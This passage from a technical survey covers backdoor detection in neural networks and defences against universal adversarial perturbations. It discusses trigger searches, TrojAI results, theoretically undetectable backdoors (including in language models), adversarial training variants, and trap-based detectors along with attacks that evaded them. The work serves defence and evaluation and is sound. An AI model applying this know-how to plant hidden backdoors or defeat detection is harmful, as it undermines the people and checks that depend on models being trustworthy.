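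EX-RAY removes most false alarms, but it also discards about a fifth of the planted triggers that ABS had found. The remaining alarms are more useful when backdoors are more common. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, the round 2 rates would give about 72 correct alarms and 340 false ones for every 10,000 models. An attacker could also try to build a trigger from genuine features of the target class, which the comparison in step 3 would tend to discard.

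Xu and colleagues also tested an attack whose trigger changes from one image to the next. Universal Soldier detected all 15 models attacked this way, while Neural Cleanse detected none. This suggests that even a variable trigger can leave a shortcut that a single perturbation can exploit.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call searching for triggers arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, particularly as the models grew. They also looked for clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged, counting only each team's best entry. These made up 4% to 14% of clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. They treat these models as candidates for natural backdoors but have not shown that each one contains a usable shortcut.

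The role of adversarial training is unclear. The organisers introduced it in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS then raised fewer false alarms for triggers of the same size. But the clean models that most teams misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the rest. Reese and colleagues found this trend in several rounds but not all, and they don't claim that the training caused the errors.

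Some backdoor detectors avoid a separate search for each class. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) learn a few fixed input patterns. A network's outputs on these patterns show whether it has a backdoor, so checking a new network takes only a few predictions. Learning the patterns beforehand requires many networks with and without backdoors.

*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) checks individual inputs by adding an untargeted universal perturbation to each image. It treats the image as triggered if the label stays the same, on the theory that the trigger overpowers the perturbation. But clean images that already belong to the dominant class also keep their label, so the detector would wrongly flag them, along with any other clean images whose label the perturbation fails to change.

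Class-by-class searches cannot detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows in theory that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but that someone with a secret key can cause to misclassify any input by changing the input slightly. The required change can differ between inputs, so there may be no common pattern to find. Reese and colleagues also consider the traditional methods infeasible for large language models, which accept too many possible inputs and can have triggers as abstract as a topic of conversation.

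### Excluding the easiest class and searching again

Class exclusion could rank a model's vulnerable classes, such as "left", "unknown" and "up" in the speech model. However, Neural Cleanse already ranks every class, since it measures each one separately. Exclusion would be useful mainly for models with many classes, where an untargeted search could find the few most vulnerable ones without trying them all.

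Other methods already save that time. Wang and colleagues needed 5.2 hours to scan all 1,283 classes of their face recognition model, but 1.3 hours when they stopped each search early and continued only with the most suspicious classes and a random sample. K-Arm, a later scanner described in the TrojAI report, concentrates its steps on the classes whose patterns are shrinking fastest, which cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with scanners that search every class. Nobody appears to have compared exclusion with these methods. Exclusion would also need several runs for each list of forbidden classes, because Vadillo and colleagues found that the dominant class can differ between runs with the same list.

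Excluding a class might also reveal a second hidden target. In a model with two backdoors, an untargeted search could keep finding the easier target, and forbidding that class should lead the search to the other. This is an inference from the speech results, which come from a clean model. The search would also need the stricter success rule, which counts only changes to permitted classes.

Wang and colleagues tested models with several planted targets. Their search recovered the correct trigger for every target, but in a traffic sign model with 43 classes, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight classes had backdoors. The ten-class example shows why. If five classes had sizes of 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18 and the others had sizes of 54, 56, 58, 61 and 66, the median would be 36 and the MAD 21.5. No index would exceed 1, although the sizes clearly form two groups. Removing flagged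 classes and repeating the test would not help, because none would be flagged, but a person could see the two groups by looking at the list of sizes.

Exclusion cannot deal with a second trigger for the same class, because it forbids the whole class, but repairing the model can. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one traffic sign class, each a white square in a different position. A single search found only one of them. They retrained the model briefly on correctly labeled images containing that trigger, then searched again. After three rounds, all nine triggers had success rates below 5%.

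The most informative result of excluding a class might be how much harder the attack becomes. In the clean toy classifier, forbidding B only doubles the perturbation length needed to fool all three inputs. In the version with the planted shortcut, forbidding C increases it fivefold, from 0.12 to 0.6. Forbidding "left" in the speech model produced no such jump. A direct test would be to train pairs of models that differ only in whether they contain a planted backdoor, then compare how much harder the attack becomes after exclusion. Even a clear difference would not identify the cause of a jump in a model of unknown origin, because a strong natural backdoor would produce the same jump.

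## Testing defences against universal perturbations

A defence can stop every universal perturbation that a search has found and still leave the model open to others. In the exclusion experiment, the speech model had effective perturbations leading to "left", "unknown" and "up", so a defence that blocked one of them might not have blocked the others.

A small example shows how a test can miss the problem. Suppose each input is a single number x, the budget is 2, and the scores are

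- A = 0
- B = x − 1.5
- C = 0.5 − (x + 1)²

The test inputs are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, all in class A. Adding −1 moves all three into C, and adding 1.7 moves all three into B. Gradient ascent on the cross-entropy searches towards negative perturbations, because C's score rises faster than B's. A defender then trains the model on the perturbation it finds. This training lowers C's score by 0.6 for every x, so C's score can no longer exceed A's. If the defender repeats the search, it moves towards C's peak again and gets stuck near −0.95 without changing any label. The measured fooling rate is 0%, even though adding 1.7 still moves all three inputs into B.

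### Training on stored perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the most obvious defence, which is to train the network on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes over the training images, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. For each image, they scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that changed the label, which caused less overfitting than adding it at full size.

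They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network, with the same budget as before. The fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%. A second round, with ten new perturbations and five more passes, gave 80.0%, and further rounds never brought the rate below 76.2%.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that a network retrained on stored perturbations overfits to them, because they stay the same while its weights change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give only fooling rates for their retrained networks, so it is unclear whether the new perturbations led to the same dominant labels as before.

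### Training against a changing perturbation

*Universal Adversarial Training* updates the perturbation throughout training. It treats the defence as a minimax problem, in which the weights w should give a low loss even under the worst shared perturbation v:

min over w, max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε, of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + v).

Computing a universal perturbation from scratch after every change to the weights would take far too long. The algorithm instead keeps one perturbation and alternates between the two sides. For each batch of images it does the following:

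1. Add v to the images and change the weights to lower the average loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to v, and move every coordinate of v by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip v to the budget.

Each update to the perturbation v uses a step as large as the budget, ε. If v starts at zero, every coordinate is always −ε, 0 or ε, and the whole perturbation can reverse in two batches. This should help v keep up with the network's weights as they change, although Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation updated this way can follow them closely enough. Smaller steps proportional to the gradient produced less robust networks.

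The alternating version takes twice as long as ordinary training. Another version updates the weights and v from the same gradient computation, which adds almost no computation to ordinary training. The table shows the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8 brightness levels.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
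|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Separate one-step perturbation for each image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Separate seven-step perturbation for each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| One shared perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| One shared perturbation, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

On ImageNet, with a budget of 10, the defence raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%. The drop in accuracy on clean images was larger here, from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack.

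### One perturbation for each class

Training against a single universal perturbation may do little to protect some classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that accuracy fell in every class except "bird". That would happen if "bird" were the dominant class, although they do not report which labels the other images received. Training on such a perturbation would do little to make the network more robust on bird images, because adding the perturbation to them doesn't cause errors.

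They therefore keep a separate perturbation for each class and apply to every image in a batch the perturbation for its correct class. One gradient computation then updates the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it. The perturbation for birds has to push birds into some other class, so the training covers at least two target classes. These perturbations would be awkward to use in an attack, since the attacker would have to know each image's class beforehand.

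Benz and colleagues tested the trained networks with ordinary universal perturbations. Each cell gives the accuracy of wide residual networks on clean images, then under attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% → 20.2% | 81.9% → 5.4% | 97.6% → 49.6% |
| Separate perturbation for each image | 86.8% → 86.1% | 60.5% → 59.8% | – |
| One shared perturbation | 94.4% → 89.8% | 76.0% → 71.8% | 89.0% → 81.3% |
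| One perturbation per class | 94.9% → 94.8% | 77.1% → 74.0% | 91.0% → 90.4% |

Class-wise training also made robustness more even across classes. A smaller CIFAR-10 network trained with one shared perturbation was still relatively weak on birds, cats, deer and dogs, and class-wise training considerably improved robustness on all four.

Benz and colleagues call the network almost immune because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by only 0.1 points, but a search that got stuck would produce the same small drop. Their attack may be weaker than the one in *Universal Adversarial Training*, since it left an ordinary network with 20.2% accuracy, while the other left a similar network with 9.2%. They report no targeted attacks, which would show whether a perturbation can still easily push images into some class.

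### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Mummadi and colleagues take a middle path between one perturbation per image and one for all images. They divide each batch into groups of s images and compute one perturbation for each group in a few gradient steps. If R denotes the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation, then

R(one for all inputs) ≤ R(one per group) ≤ R(one per input).

The inequalities hold because an attacker who may choose separate perturbations can choose the same one every time. Lowering the middle quantity therefore limits the loss from a universal perturbation. The limit is tighter with larger groups, and computing the perturbations takes no longer than in standard adversarial training.

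Robustness is measured here as the smallest ℓ∞ size at which a universal perturbation causes 75% errors. On CIFAR-10, this size was 14.9 brightness levels for an undefended network, which had 93.3% accuracy on clean images. Training with groups of 64 raised the size to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with an accuracy of 89.9%. At the same accuracy, training with separate perturbations gave sizes about 5 levels lower. The defence mostly works by forcing the attacker to use perturbations this large, which are plainly visible.

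The smallest effective perturbation could be smaller than the one measured, because the search may miss it. The supplement to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2019) contains some suspicious jumps in measured robustness. Three CIFAR-10 networks, whose training differed only in the size of the perturbations (18, 22 and 26 levels), scored 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. The middle network might be much more robust than the other two, or the search may have missed smaller perturbations that work against it.

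The supplement also has the most direct evidence on what adversarial training does to dominant classes. Its histograms show the labels that networks gave to 10,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes under an untargeted universal perturbation. The undefended network gave nearly all the misclassified images the same label. Judging by the histograms' scales, this label was given to roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 images. In the seven defended networks, the most common label was given to between about 1,400 and 4,000.

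Training therefore weakened the dominant classes without removing them, since an even spread would give each label only 50 images. The perturbations compared all produce an error rate of 75% or slightly more, but their sizes range from 8.5 levels for the undefended network to as much as 28.9 for the defended ones. Each histogram also shows only one perturbation, and nobody excluded the leading class to see which would lead next.

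### Repairing a finished model

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repair a model that someone else has trained, without computing any universal perturbations. They apply softmax to the activity of a layer near the end of the network and calculate the entropy of the result, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. Universal perturbations lowered this entropy sharply in the deeper layers. To repair the network, they create images that produce low entropy in the chosen layer and fine-tune the network to classify both these and clean images correctly. The repair uses at most 5% of the training data.

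The tests covered seven networks, each with perturbations aimed at eight randomly chosen target classes. The table compares the repair with other defences. The first row is averaged over all seven networks, and the rows for adversarial training and stored perturbations are averaged over six.

| Defence | Images sent to the target class | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
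| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| Ten stored perturbations, target known | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, target known | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
| DensePure, which removes noise from inputs | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |

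Without a defence, the perturbations had sent 79.4% of images to the target class and left the networks with 12.6% accuracy.

The main tests appear to reuse perturbations computed before the repair, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed new ones against their retrained network. If so, the 2.8% shows that the old perturbations stopped working, but it is little evidence of how well the repaired network resists new ones.

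Blocking the target class also doesn't guarantee correct labels. Selective feature regeneration, which adds extra layers to repair vulnerable features, let only 1.1% of images reach the target, but accuracy under attack was 46.8%, so most of the errors must have gone to other classes. Democratic Training had a similar problem on VGG-19, where only 7.7% of perturbed images reached the target but accuracy was 43.1%, compared with about 66% on clean images. In their main results, Sun and colleagues do not say whether one class received most of these errors.

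Eight random targets are also a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If 50 of the classes were still easy to reach after the repair, eight random choices would miss all of them about two thirds of the time.

### Detecting and rejecting altered inputs

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect the perturbation. One early method puts a second network in front of the classifier to detect and remove perturbations, and another adds extra classifiers that flag them. Mummadi and colleagues object that both methods assume the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

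Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, avoid this mistake by attacking the classifier and its rejection rule together. Their model recognises 11 ways of encoding information in a radio wave. It passes the network's final features to a second classifier, a support vector machine, whose scores depend on how close the features are to those of selected training examples. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal. They set the threshold so that the system rejects 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise classify correctly.

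Their search resembles the 2016 algorithm, but a step succeeds only if the signal gets a wrong label and a score above the threshold. For each signal, the search calculates how large a step towards each class would have to be to succeed, and takes the shortest. They computed each perturbation from 50 signals, tested it on 5,490 others, and repeated this ten times.

When the perturbation was as powerful as the background noise, with an ℓ2 norm about 30% of the average signal's, accuracy was almost 20% higher with the defence than without it. This result is more convincing than a test with an attacker unaware of the defence. Still, the search always takes the nearest class for each signal, so, like DeepFool, it can settle on one dominant class and miss other perturbations. The receiver also loses any rejected signal, so it would help to report correct labels, rejections and accepted errors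 separately for each class.

### Planting traps

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) deliberately plant a faint pattern in the model for each class they want to protect. They do this during training, as an attacker would plant a backdoor trigger. A search for adversarial perturbations should then move towards the planted pattern, because it offers the shortest route to the class.

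After training, the defender records the average internal activity that each pattern causes as that pattern's signature. When a new input arrives, the system uses cosine similarity to compare the activity it causes with the signature for the predicted class, and flags the input if the two are too similar.

One defence plants a trap for every class in an image model. In tests on four models, one of which had 1,283 classes, it lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.04 points. With a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, it caught at least 94% of the images altered by six standard attacks. The attacks were all targeted and made a separate perturbation for each image. A search for a universal perturbation should also lead to the traps, since each trap is itself a universal perturbation, but these experiments did not test that.

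A trap (a planted shortcut) for a single class would give little protection against universal perturbations, because a search that avoids that class would never find it. Planting a trap for every class removes this gap. It also keeps Neural Cleanse from detecting the traps, because its outlier test fails when every class has one.

Independent evaluations found that the traps fail against attackers who know how they work. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the detection rate of the basic version to 0% without enlarging the perturbations. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose two changes: comparing a random selection of neurons, and planting several traps per class. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) then defeated a version with randomly selected neurons,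 and the designers of the traps confirmed that the attack had escaped detection.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) trains a model so that attacks on its safety training lead to decoy answers of little practical use. Decoys that are obvious nonsense may be too unlike real harmful answers to divert an attack, but realistic ones may give the attacker something useful.

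### What standard robustness tests cover

Tests for ordinary adversarial perturbations already deal with searches that get stuck. A multi-targeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class t, maximising f_t(x + r) − f_a(x + r), where a is the correct class. The attack succeeds if any search does. In the example at the start of this section, the search aimed at B would move to the right and find the weakness that the untargeted search missed.

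AutoAttack, a widely used test suite that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines four attacks. One is an untargeted gradient search, two are targeted searches that try the nine most likely wrong classes for each image, and the fourth is a random search that uses only the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

By the inequality above, a model that resists separate perturbations for every input also resists universal perturbations of the same size. A good AutoAttack result is therefore evidence of resistance to universal perturbations, as long as the attacks were close to the best possible and the budget was the same. But budgets for universal perturbations are usually larger. *Universal Adversarial Training* reports that no ImageNet model of its time could withstand separate perturbations with the budget of 10 that is standard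 for universal ones. When every model fails against separate perturbations, that test can't show which models resist universal ones.

Models can rank differently on the two kinds of robustness. Mummadi and colleagues trained two networks to label every pixel in street scenes, then looked for the smallest perturbations that made the networks output the labels of a completely different scene.

| Training | Separate perturbation for each image | Universal perturbation |
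|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 11 levels | 62.5 levels |
| Shared within groups of five images | 5.9 levels | 111.7 levels |

They explain that a perturbation made for one image can erase details of that image, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation cannot erase details of unseen images, so it has to add patterns from the target scene. Training with shared perturbations protects mainly against these added patterns. A tester who used only perturbations made for individual images would pick the wrong network for resisting universal ones.

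AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, where it picks the most likely wrong labels for each image. A dominant class for VGG-16, such as "brain coral", may not be among the nine for a picture of a terrier. AutoAttack's main result, the share of images still classified correctly, also doesn't show which classes the others moved to.

### Adding class exclusion

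The exclusion experiment suggests an addition to these tests. What follows is a proposal, and none of the defence experiments described above used it.

A tester would attack the complete defended system, including any detector, and compute every perturbation afresh. After several unrestricted searches from different starting points, the tester would exclude the leading class, search again, and continue until the fooling rate fell to the level of random noise. Gradient searches need a loss that takes the excluded classes into account. For an input with original label a and a list R of excluded classes, one option is to maximise the average of

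min( max_{j∉R, j≠a} f_j(x + v) − max_{j∈R or j=a} f_j(x + v), κ ).

The difference is positive exactly when the input gets a permitted wrong label. The limit κ stops the search from pushing an input further once the difference is large enough. If a detector is present, the attack should count as successful on an input only if the detector also accepts that input.

The report on a defence would then contain three results:

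1. **The fooling rate for each original class.** In a model with 43 traffic signs, a perturbation that fools every stop sign and nothing else has an average fooling rate of only 2.3% if the signs are equally common.
2. **The dominant classes and their shares of the errors.** These would show whether the defence removed a dominant class, replaced it or spread the errors out.
3. **The fooling rate after each exclusion.** This would show whether the remaining weakness depends on one class.

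Three invented models illustrate the third result.

| Model | No exclusion | One class excluded | Two classes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, mostly "ship" | 8%, mostly "frog" | 7%, mostly "truck" |
| 2 | 30%, mostly "ship" | 28%, mostly "frog" | 27%, mostly "truck" |
| 3 | 5%, mostly "ship" | 40%, mostly "frog" | 12%, mostly "truck" |

Models 1 and 2 look equally robust in an ordinary test. Most of model 1's weakness involves "ship", so further training against that class might help. Model 2 has several weaknesses of similar size, so removing one would change little.

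Model 3 looks the safest, at 5%, until the tester excludes "ship" and the rate rises to 40%. Exclusion only narrows the search, so a perfect unrestricted search would have reached at least 40%. The 5% is therefore the result of a failed search, and the tester should report the highest rate from any of the searches. A rise of a point or two would mean little, since rates in the speech experiment varied by several points between runs with the same settings.

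With ten classes, a tester can aim a separate search at each class and use exclusion as a check on untargeted attacks. With 1,000 classes, targeting each one takes 1,000 searches, even without repeats. A tester could instead do ten runs without exclusion and ten more after each of nine exclusions, for a total of 100. These runs could still miss a class that is easy to reach but never becomes dominant.
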